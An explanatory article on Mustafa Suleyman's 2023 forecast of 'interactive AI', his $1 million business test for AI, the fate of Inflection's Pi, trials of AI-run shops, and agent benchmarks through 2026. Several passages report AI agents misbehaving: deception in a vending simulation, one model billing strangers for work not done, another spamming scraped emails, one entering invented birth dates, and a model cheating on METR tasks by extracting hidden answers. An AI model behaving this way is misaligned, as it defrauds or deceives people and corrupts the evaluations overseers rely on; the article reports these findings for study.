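# Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 forecast that interactive AI would follow generative AI

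## The September 2023 interview and Inflection's plans

In September 2023, the British AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman told Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review that he expected software he called interactive AI to follow chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person would give such a system a goal in ordinary language, and the system would pursue it by operating other software and dealing with people and other AI systems. Such systems are now usually called agents. The release of ChatGPT less than a year earlier had brought a mass public to generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in training.

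Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought it in 2014, and he later ran its applied work. According to Fast Company's *Why DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman left Google*, he spent his last two years at Google pressing for a conversational version of search, and left in January 2022 after executives hesitated, partly because they feared damaging the search advertising business. He then started Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher. Inflection's one consumer product was Pi, short for "personal intelligence", a free chatbot launched in May 2023 as a kind and supportive companion. Suleyman was therefore forecasting a market in which his own company meant to compete.

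The best-known line from the interview, that generative AI is "just a phase", is probably not Suleyman's. OODA Loop (2023) reprinted Heaven's introduction, where the phrase appears outside quotation marks as Heaven's summary of the conversation. Business Insider's *The next phase in AI is interactive bots that'll carry out tasks* (2023), published on the Monday after the interview appeared, put the same words in quotation marks and attributed them to Suleyman. In his verbatim remarks, Suleyman describes waves of AI, which is a weaker claim than saying that generative AI is a phase that will end.

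### The three waves

Suleyman said the first wave of AI was classification, in which deep learning showed that a computer could learn to sort images, video, audio and language into types. The Independent's *ChatGPT AI is about to be eclipsed by 'interactive AI'* quoted him describing the second, generative wave as one "where you take that input data and produce new data". The third "will be the interactive phase". He said technology until then had been "static" and did roughly what people told it to do, while the next kind would have "the potential freedom, if you give it, to take actions".

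Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid. A first-wave classifier reads the message and outputs the label "damaged goods" with a probability. A clerk or a fixed rule does everything else. A second-wave model drafts a polite reply offering a refund, but the clerk still has to issue it. A third-wave system starts from a goal, such as settling the complaint within the shop's returns policy. It looks up the order, issues the refund and books a courier to collect the kettle.

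The third case runs as a fairly simple loop. The surrounding software gives the model the complaint, the goal and a list of the available tools, with the inputs that each tool needs. The model then outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as the order-lookup tool and the customer's order number. A language model cannot open a database by itself, so ordinary software runs the lookup and adds the result (one kettle, £40, delivered on Tuesday) to the text that the model processes next. The model then outputs a call to the refund tool for £40, and the software carries it out, perhaps after checking the sum against a limit or asking a member of staff to approve it. A third call requests a courier collection on Thursday. If the courier's system returns an error because Thursday is full, the software passes the error to the model, which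 may request Friday instead. The loop stops when the model outputs a closing message to the customer instead of another tool call, or when the software reaches a cap on the number of steps.

The system differs from an ordinary automated script because nobody wrote that sequence of steps in advance. Its mistakes are also more serious than a bad draft, which the clerk can delete, because a refund to the wrong account has already left the bank.

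Suleyman's remarks contain five claims that later events can test:

- People will give an AI a "general, high-level goal" and leave the steps to it.
- The AI will use all the tools it has to reach that goal. Thubron, in *DeepMind co-founder predicts "third wave" of AI*, quoted both of these.
- It will talk to other people and to other AIs along the way.
- Conversation is "the future interface". Users will talk to an AI "instead of just clicking on buttons and typing", and the word "just" leaves room for some clicking to survive.
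- Inflection will build this. "This is what we're going to do with Pi," Suleyman said, in the passage that the Genetic Literacy Project (2023) reprinted.

None of the widely reprinted passages says when the third wave would arrive, but two reporters supplied a year at second hand. Fast Company's writer, who visited Inflection in early September 2023, reported Suleyman as saying that "next year" Pi would know how to act on a user's behalf and reason through longer tasks with many steps. In December, DW's *Interactive AI to break onto the scene in 2024* (2023) reported, without quoting him, that Suleyman expected interactive AI to have a noticeable effect in 2024, and added that other industry figures thought true interactivity was still several years off. It is fair to hold the promise about Pi to 2024, but there is little evidence of a deadline for the wave as a whole.

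### Whether the third wave is a new wave

Suleyman's sequence, with interactive AI following generative AI, oversimplifies the history. Researchers were building agents long before anyone spoke of generative AI, and some of the best-known ones came from his own laboratory, DeepMind. It made its name with programs that learned to play video games, which it published work on in 2013. Such a program repeatedly reads the screen, chooses a move and processes the result, which makes it an agent by any ordinary definition. DeepMind staff also co-wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper on how a human operator could override a misbehaving machine. The Independent mentioned the paper in its report on the interview.

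The two waves overlapped, as interactive AI was already on sale in a crude form when Suleyman described it as the successor to generative AI. Four months before the interview, Kahn (2023) noted in *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener* that the start-ups Adept AI and Qatalog were working on assistants that carry out tasks for businesses, and that ChatGPT could do something similar with the right plugins and connections to other software.

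Today's agents also run on generative models. In the kettle example, every tool call is generated text, and without the model the agent could not decide on the refund or rebook the courier. The third wave therefore extends the second, and a reader who took "just a phase" to mean that generative AI would fade away was mistaken.

Suleyman could reply that the waves describe what people mainly use AI for, and that each was always going to build on the one before. Generation builds on classification because a language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word fragment from many thousands of options, and choosing among fixed options is what a classifier does. He could add that the game-playing agents worked in closed environments with a short list of moves and a score to maximise, whereas an assistant that takes a goal in plain English and works across email, shops and banks is different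 for the person using it, even if the textbook definition covers both. This reply succeeds if the scheme is meant to describe products. It gives up the reading in which one technology displaces another, but Suleyman's quoted words never required that reading.

### Delegated tasks and autonomy

In the same month, Suleyman gave an interview that seems to contradict the promise about Pi. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked him when AI might become dangerous in itself, rather than in the hands of bad people. Suleyman put that roughly a decade away, but said it could come sooner if AI gained autonomy or recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own code or training. He said Inflection was "not working on either of those capabilities" and was "not an AGI company", meaning that it was not trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that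 matches people at all kinds of tasks.

Under Suleyman's definition of autonomy, an AI could take actions without being autonomous, so his two interviews are consistent. He told Wiblin that an autonomous system would design its own goals, learn to use arbitrary tools and make decisions "completely independently of human oversight". The Pi he described to Heaven would get its goal from the user and use the tools it had, which suggests a set that Inflection had chosen. It would have freedom to act only "if you give it", and Business Insider quoted him as wanting "limits that an AI can't cross".

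The distinction is clear at the extremes and blurry between them. If the owner of the kettle tells a personal assistant to get the money back, the assistant has to decide whether a replacement would do, how hard to press the shop, and whether to dispute the charge with the card company if the shop stalls. The owner set none of those smaller goals. The more general the instruction, the more of them the system has to supply, and Suleyman himself called the instructions he had in mind "general". Oversight also comes in degrees. A user who approves each payment supervises the system more closely than one who skims a summary at the end of the day.

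Suleyman's use of the term shifted in the same way. Discussing an AI that runs an online business while a human registers the company and manages the bank account, he told Wiblin that individual components "could be done autonomously". He was using the word in its everyday sense of working unattended, and Pi would have needed a lot of that kind of autonomy. Wiblin also pointed out that many people were already trying to turn language models into agents that need less and less supervision. Suleyman replied that such work need not be an existential threat, though it marked "the beginning of a trajectory towards a greater threat". If he is right, a company that builds delegated agents, whatever it calls them, is at least near the start of that trajectory.

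His other safety argument fits the third wave less well. He told both Kahn and Wiblin that Pi was safer than its rivals because Inflection had deliberately kept it from being general. At launch, it would not write code, school essays or a marketing strategy. But an assistant that accepts any high-level goal and uses every tool it has is very general. To build what he promised Heaven, Inflection would have had to give up some of the narrowness that he said made Pi safer. The distinction between delegated tasks and autonomy does not resolve this conflict.

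### What became of Pi

In June 2023 Inflection AI announced that it had raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, Hoffman, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, bringing its total funding to $1.525 billion. It also said it was building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which were then in high demand among large AI developers. Fast Company put the cost of the cluster at $1.2 billion, nearly four-fifths of the company's total funding. The magazine also wrote as if all 22,000 chips were in place by September, but Suleyman told Wiblin that 6,000 were in operation and that the rest were due by December. Inflection had about 40 employees.

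Suleyman told Fast Company that Inflection's model would be "10 times larger than GPT-4 in the spring". GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model at the time. Inflection released its next model, Inflection-2.5, on 7 March 2024. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) reported that training took 40% of the computing used for GPT-4, and that the model achieved more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance on a set of tests. That was efficient, but far below the scale Suleyman had announced.

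Suleyman told Kahn that Pi would become a "chief of staff" that coordinates and schedules, but that performing tasks was a "secondary phase" and Inflection was starting with simple conversation. Kahn wrote that the first version could "just talk and listen", though it remembered at least the last 100 turns of a conversation, whereas ChatGPT at the time did not carry turns over from one chat to the next. Ten months later, the March 2024 announcement listed better coding and mathematics and a live web search. A web search may involve a tool call, but it only fetches information and changes nothing outside the chat. The announcement mentioned no bookings, purchases or messages sent for a user. In it, Inflection claimed a million daily users and an average conversation length of 33 minutes.

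On 19 March 2024, twelve days after that announcement, Microsoft hired away the people who were building the third wave at Inflection. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees that Suleyman would run a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, as its main product. Nadella wrote that "several members" of the Inflection team were coming too, but Bloomberg Law's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024) reported that most of the staff had left, and the UK's competition regulator later said almost all of them had. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) presented the change as a renewed focus on supplying models to businesses, under a new chief executive, Sean White, and promised no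 immediate changes to Pi.

The best outside evidence of how Pi was doing comes from the Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), which ranks Pi tenth of 14 chatbots by UK web visits in February 2024. Pi's traffic barely grew between January and April, while that of many rivals grew substantially. The ranking is rough because web visits leave out people who used the mobile app, but it fits poorly with Inflection's claim in March that growth was accelerating. Microsoft argued to the regulator that subscriptions from such a small user base were unlikely to cover the cost of Inflection's models. The authority concluded that the deal counted as a merger but allowed it, partly because Pi put so little pressure on its competitors.

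Pi almost certainly never took actions on users' behalf while Suleyman ran the company, and there is no sign that it did afterwards. The authority redacted Pi's product plans in the published decision, so the public cannot tell how close the feature was. In August 2024 Inflection began to cap messages from free users to save its chips for business customers, which suggests it was not about to expand Pi. The App Store entry for *Pi* advertises a "conversational AI" to chat with and learn from.

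In September 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft's deal with Inflection let the former Inflection team continue its consumer product plans at Microsoft. It also described assistants that take actions for users, such as making an online purchase, as "nascent" across the industry. Suleyman had promised such features in Pi for that year. In December 2025, Bloomberg (2025) asked him about Copilot Actions, a Microsoft feature that types and clicks in a browser for the user. The feature was still experimental and not generally available. He said that "it can do it" but "doesn't always get it right."

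## The Coming Wave and the test of whether an AI can make $1 million

In the interview with Heaven, Suleyman did not say how anyone would know that interactive AI had arrived. *The Coming Wave*, the book he published that month with the British writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar, proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million, which looks simple to score from a bank statement. The test appears in the book's chapter on AI, but most of the book is about whether governments can contain AI and synthetic biology.

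### Artificial capable intelligence

Suleyman designed the test to detect what he calls artificial capable intelligence, or ACI. *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*, a reader's summary, quotes the book's definition of ACI as AI that can "achieve complex goals and tasks with minimal oversight". This is a higher bar than interactive AI in Suleyman's sense, which includes an agent that arranges the return of a broken kettle, whereas ACI could run the shop that sold it.

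In his July 2023 essay *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) complained that people argued either about the AI already on their phones or about a speculative general intelligence "due to arrive at some hazy point in the future". He expected a stage between the two to come sooner and still disrupt work and politics. He wrote that workers need only a computer for a vast range of business tasks, so an AI that could use one competently might sell, hire and plan under a small team of managers. At Davos in January 2024, he went further and called the term "intelligence" a "distraction", according to *Google DeepMind cofounder says AI can act like an entrepreneur and inventor* (Mok, 2024).

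This is practical because people who disagree about whether a chatbot understands anything can still agree on whether it sold a thousand kettles. But "complex" and "minimal" are matters of degree, so the definition of ACI is only as precise as the test used with it.

### The instruction and the work

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds a typed conversation and guesses whether the other party is a machine. Suleyman thought language models had nearly passed it, but that this had taught people little about what the models could achieve. His Modern Turing Test instead gives an AI $100,000 and an instruction: "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". In the book, the platform is Amazon.

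He described the work in Marketplace's *It’s imperative* (2023). The AI would research what people like, invent a product and contact a manufacturer, perhaps in China. It would negotiate the price and the blueprint, have the goods shipped straight to buyers, list them online and produce the marketing. If it chose a travel kettle, for example, it might find from reviews that folding kettles leak, commission a better seal and collect quotes from several factories. It would also have to pay a laboratory to boil water in the sample, because it could not physically do the test itself.

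The test allowed "minor human oversight", so humans could still approve various steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that this condition was a "sort of cheeky addition", but a very significant one.

### What was missing in 2023

Suleyman thought many of the parts already existed. Models could write copy and draw pictures, and AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model to choose and attempt its next task, could link tasks together. He also named several parts that still needed work.

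Hierarchical planning means breaking a goal into smaller goals and keeping them consistent. The goal of making $1 million breaks down into choosing a product, having it made and selling it. Having it made breaks down further into getting quotes, getting a sample, signing a contract and setting a delivery date. If the factory runs three weeks late, the AI has to delay the advertising too, or it will pay for clicks on a product it cannot supply.

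The AI also needs a reliable memory. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a business that runs for months produces far more. Other software has to store old orders and promises and retrieve the relevant ones when needed. Suleyman also wanted accurate databases of components and logistics.

Developers were still building the connections an AI would need to send requests to banks and manufacturers. They were also trying to combine language models with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its score by trial and error, as DeepMind's game-playing programs did. A model trained on text learns what a supply contract looks like but gets no practice at making one profitable. A video game returns a score within seconds, but a new product may take months to show whether it was a good idea.

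Suleyman wrote that there should be a conversation and "likely, a pause" before anyone used such a system in the real world.

### What would count as a pass

Suleyman's instruction doesn't specify whether the $1 million is revenue, profit or a final bank balance. If it is revenue, an AI could pass without making any profit by spending $100,000 on stock and advertising, selling the stock for $100,000, and doing this ten times. If the bank balance has to reach $1 million, the AI needs $900,000 of profit. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* took the target to be $1 million of profit. The World Economic Forum (2024) later quoted Suleyman describing an AI that makes and sells a new product "to make a profit", which suggests he meant profit of some kind.

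If the test is read as requiring profit, it is extremely hard to pass. Suppose each round of ordering, shipping and selling takes a month, and the AI reinvests everything. To grow its money tenfold in six rounds, it must earn a return of about 47% after all costs in each round. At 10% a round, it would need 25 rounds, or just over two years.

Very few competent shopkeepers achieve a tenfold return, and Hackaday pointed out that most humans would fail the test too. Failure is therefore weak evidence that an AI lacks ability, because such a return may not have been possible in that market at the time. The test could also get harder as AI improves, since thousands of capable agents would compete for the same customers and bid up the price of the same advertisements.

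An AI could also pass the test by luck. Hackaday asked how often the AI would have to succeed, given that human founders who make a million often fail with their next company. Suppose an AI has a 3% chance of passing by luck. If 100 people each try it once, the chance that at least one gets a pass is about 95%. A convincing trial would have to fix the number of attempts in advance and report them all.

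Hackaday also joked that a spreadsheet picking mutual funds could pass the test, given enough time. The July 2023 wording rules that out by requiring the AI to make the money on a retail platform within a few months. But *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes a shorter version Suleyman gave in January 2026, which has neither condition but adds the word "legally".

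Human approval is hard to police because a supervisor who rejects nine of an AI's ten proposed products has chosen the product. One commenter on Hackaday's article expected most people to cheat by letting a human follow the AI's instructions. Organisers could limit this by publishing every human intervention, but Suleyman didn't set a maximum number.

Gizmodo mocked the test as judging an AI by whether it can get rich quick. Suleyman told Marketplace that the dollar was only a unit of measurement, and there is a good case for his choice. A model can do well in an exam or a chat by producing plausible text, but that isn't enough to deal with a factory that ships late or a customer who wants a refund, and one failed step can ruin the whole venture. Failures prove little, but repeated passes under published rules would be very hard to explain without real ability. *How to Test for Artificial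 General Intelligence* offers an alternative, in which a computer must do work tasks as well as a skilled human. This test doesn't depend on the market, but someone has to judge whose work is better.

### The dates

In June 2023 Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* reported that Suleyman expected an AI to pass the $1 million test within two years. In his July essay he wrote, more cautiously, that this "could be as little as two years away". In September he told 80,000 Hours that it was "plausible" an AI would pass with minor human oversight in two years. His book made a bolder prediction, in a passage quoted by a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, of success "with a few minor human interventions within the next year" and probably full autonomy in three to five years. At Davos four months later, Suleyman was "pretty sure" that the ability would be cheap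 and widely available within five years.

The book's one-year forecast was the most precise of these, and it was wrong. "As little as two years" gives only an earliest date, so it could still be correct even though no AI had passed the test by July 2025. The book's forecast period for an AI to pass the test fully autonomously began in September 2026 and runs to September 2028.

In late 2025, the expected pass was still about two years away, according to *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), a set of notes on a podcast with Suleyman. *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), a third-party summary of his February 2026 interview with Financial Times editor Roula Khalaf, reports that he believed models would pass the test that year. The summary paraphrases him on this point and gives a much earlier date than the podcast notes, so it is weak evidence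 that he set a firm deadline. If he did predict a pass in 2026, less than a month remains for it to happen.

### Trials of AI-run businesses

As of early December 2026, no AI had publicly passed the test, and no published trial had come close. A private operator whose AI was making that much money might well keep quiet about it.

In an early forerunner of the test, the writer Jackson Fall asked GPT-4 in March 2023 to act as an entrepreneur with a budget of $100, according to ACS's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money*. GPT-4 told him to buy a cheap web address and set up a site earning commission on eco-friendly products, but Fall had to carry out the plan himself.

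Most of the later trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) put a model in charge of a simulated vending machine. It could email suppliers, search for products and check its balance, and it delegated physical jobs such as stocking the machine to a second AI. *Vending-Bench 2* made the simulation harsher, with late deliveries, refund demands and suppliers who try to cheat. Each model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its spot and trades for a simulated year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, about 31 times its starting money.

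That multiple is well above Suleyman's tenfold, but $500 is much easier to multiply than $100,000, and there were no real customers. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. *AutoVend* (2026) simulated a network of machines supplied from a shared warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money, and found that four of five AI agents did worse than a fixed set of stock-control rules. Some models also made money in ways that bear on the word "legally". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported deceptive behaviour by several Anthropic models in the simulation.

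Real customers have been harder for AI agents to handle. In Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs ran in 2025, a Claude model managed a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), another AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away its stock.

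Andon Labs opened two larger businesses in April 2026. One is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, which started with $100,000, according to *World's first AI store manager*. This is the same stake as Suleyman's, though the shop is a physical one. Luna signed a lease, bargained with suppliers and hired staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy it had written. By September the shop was losing money fast. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) saw no purpose in the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. If that is right, its losses are a poor guide to what an AI could earn in a business chosen for profit.

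The other business is a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, had a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that Mona arranged the electricity, the job advertisements and a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves. Within about a month it had spent more than $16,000 and taken in $5,700. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, because Mona has no record of an old order once it drops out of the window. Suleyman had raised this memory problem in his essay three years earlier. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported that in November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at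 least as much as the café took in.

Trials in which AIs run online businesses are closer to the test as written. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None of them made any money. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 sent unsolicited emails to job seekers whose addresses it had collected from a web forum. Most of the agents were idle more than half the time.

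The newest trial is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Under the rules described by Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each business had a bank account, a debit card, card payments and a browser, so the financial connections that Suleyman found missing in 2023 were in place. The agents could not seek customers by contacting strangers, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. That effectively ruled out the route Suleyman had described, in which an AI designs a product and has a factory make it.

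All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, on 12 sales worth $826:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. It read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away a paying customer it could have served in time. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

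Andon Labs concluded that the best models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. Fable's results give that some support, although its 77-hour run was very short. Fable turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same spending and average sale, its revenue would have been about $1,640 instead of $698. Its five businesses would then have lost about $70 in total, not counting the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs did not publish.

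## How AI agents developed from 2023 to December 2026

The agents in Andon Labs' December 2026 trial lost money but kept their businesses running for 77 hours, whereas agents in 2023 often got stuck within minutes. The basic loop of tool calls and results barely changed in between, but agents gained access to far more software and became much better at taking many steps in a row without going wrong.

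### From AutoGPT to teams of agents

AutoGPT, released in March 2023, made the idea of AI agents famous, but it often repeated the same search or drifted from its goal. In June 2023, OpenAI released models trained to output tool calls in a fixed format. Before that, developers had to extract commands from ordinary prose, where one unexpected word could break the program. Even with these models, a programmer had to connect each tool by hand.

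In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer through its screen. Software sends the model a screenshot, the model outputs an action such as a click at a given point, and the software performs it and sends a new screenshot. Claude could therefore use programs that nobody had adapted for AI, such as an old booking form, but it was slow and a misplaced click could open the wrong menu. A month later Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools, so that a developer who had connected a calendar to one model did not have to start again for the next.

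Companies began selling agents for particular kinds of work in 2025. OpenAI's Operator used a web browser, and its deep research agent read dozens of pages and wrote a report. Anthropic's Claude Code edited a programmer's files and ran the tests. Programming suited agents because a failed test returns an error message that the model can use to fix the code, and programmers can undo a bad change. Programming also suited training by trial and error. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this training drove the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

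In 2026 agents began to finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers also used several agents on one job, with one dividing it up and the others doing the parts at the same time.

### Two measures of progress

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run an agent on the tasks and fit a curve to its results:

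chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and b sets how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, which the agent may finish in ten minutes.

GPT-4 had a time horizon of roughly five minutes in 2023, meaning it could complete tasks that take a person about that long. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 2 hours 17 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* put Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, at about 12 hours. The writer had earlier forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI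 Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

These numbers become less precise as they grow. When METR expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty, so a steady doubling time can hide uneven progress. Tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, which makes going from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

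Cheating is another problem. In June 2026 METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model broke the rules, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In the full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

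OSWorld tests something closer to Suleyman's everyday assistant. It gives an agent a working computer and a task in ordinary desktop software, then runs a script that checks the computer to see whether the task is done. In the original 2024 experiments, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. In August 2026, the journalist 赵 (2026) reported in *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* that Shizai Agent, made by a Chinese company, had scored 90.2%.

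Researchers have since made harder versions of OSWorld. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reported that an agent called Sai scored 73% on OSWorld 2.0, against 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking only the final state of a task also misses what the agent did along the way, including wasted clicks that do no harm in a spreadsheet but can do harm on a payment page. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, split more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals and scored each one. Claude Opus 5 got 83.4% on the ordinary OSWorld but 75.7% on this version.

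### Why reliability governed the timing

If an agent has to take 20 steps to return a kettle, and each step independently has a 95% chance of success, it will complete the task about 36% of the time (0.95^20). That agent can be impressive in a demonstration but is far too unreliable for regular work. At 99% per step, the success rate for the whole task rises to 82%, and at 99.9% it reaches 98%.

The same calculation explains why horizons grew so fast. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. At 99% the task can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% nearly 700. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times longer, so ability seems to jump even when errors fall steadily.

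Real agents can also notice and repair mistakes. If an agent fixes four out of five errors, 95% reliability per step becomes an effective 99%. This works when the courier's system reports that Thursday is full, but not when the refund has gone to the wrong account and no error message comes back. The steps also aren't independent, because an agent that starts with the wrong order number will get everything after it wrong too.

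METR's figures for GPT-5 allow a rough check on the simple model, which assumes a constant failure rate per minute of human work. Under that assumption, GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes. GPT-5 failed at more short tasks than the simple model predicts, presumably because some tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to their length.

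The gap seems to be much wider in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark projections with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. The projected 80% time horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, was 26.7 hours for the start of September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate from its own work, which was therefore about 12 minutes. Naam reconstructed the projection from a general index of AI ability, and METR did not measure it directly. Some real requests may also be impossible to fulfil. If 15% were, even a superb agent could never succeed at more than 85%, and its 80% horizon would look very short. Even so, these problems would have to be enormous to account for a factor of 133.

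Other evidence supports this. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, and METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

### The forecast about GPT-6

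In a 2024 podcast with the investor Seth Rosenberg, Suleyman said that models were about 80% accurate at taking actions and that users would need 99% before they trusted them. At 80% accuracy per step, a 20-step task would succeed about 1% of the time. The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed* reported his estimate that reaching 99% would take two more generations of models, up to 100 times more computing power and perhaps another two years. Until then, he expected agents to work independently only in narrow uses.

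GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026, so Suleyman's date for the model was close. But agents became useful well before then. Programmers were delegating real work to them in 2025, and Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours half a year before GPT-6 Astra. Suleyman's exception for narrow uses covers part of this, since programming is one field, but software work is too large a part of the economy to count as a minor exception.

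He was also too optimistic about what GPT-6 would bring. By METR's measure, GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a working week, far below 99%. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the models that fell short of Epoch's employee standard. After two generations, models could complete much longer tasks, but they were not the dependable assistants he had said people would trust.

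In October 2024, Suleyman also said in Madrona's *IA Summit 2024 Fireside Chat* that he was "pretty sure" AIs would have very good memory within 18 months. That period ended in April 2026, when Andon Labs opened its Stockholm café, whose AI manager kept losing track of old orders. The agent was badly equipped and better memory may have existed elsewhere, but its failures show that developers could not yet take good memory for granted.

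Suleyman's newest forecast sets a later date than his previous one and claims less. In February 2026 he expected AI to fully automate most tasks that involve "sitting down at a computer" within 12 to 18 months. On 7 December, Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, quoted him as expecting models to exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge work tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. Exceeding human performance is a weaker claim than full automation because a model can beat people at a task on average and still need someone to catch its failures.

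### Christmas shopping and Microsoft's own agents

In December 2025 the journalist Mishal Husain asked Suleyman whether she could be buying her Christmas presents through an autonomous agent a year later. "I'm pretty certain that you will be," he said. Bloomberg published the interview, which also ran on the podcast The Mishal Husain Show as *Mustafa Suleyman Isn’t Like Everyone Else in Silicon Valley*.

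The forecast has almost certainly come true if it means only that an agent can buy a present, since the agents in Andon Labs' trial were able to buy advertising. But Husain was asking about something an ordinary person could use, and she had just pointed out that Microsoft's own agent was not available where she lived.

The 2026 shopping season was still under way in early December, so there was no full-season count of how many people shopped through agents. Many retail statistics about AI do not count purchases made by agents. Adobe reported that traffic from AI services to American retail sites on Black Friday 2025 was 805% higher than a year earlier, but that figure counts people who clicked a link in a chatbot and then shopped themselves. A fair test of Suleyman's forecast would count only orders in which the agent filled the basket and paid.

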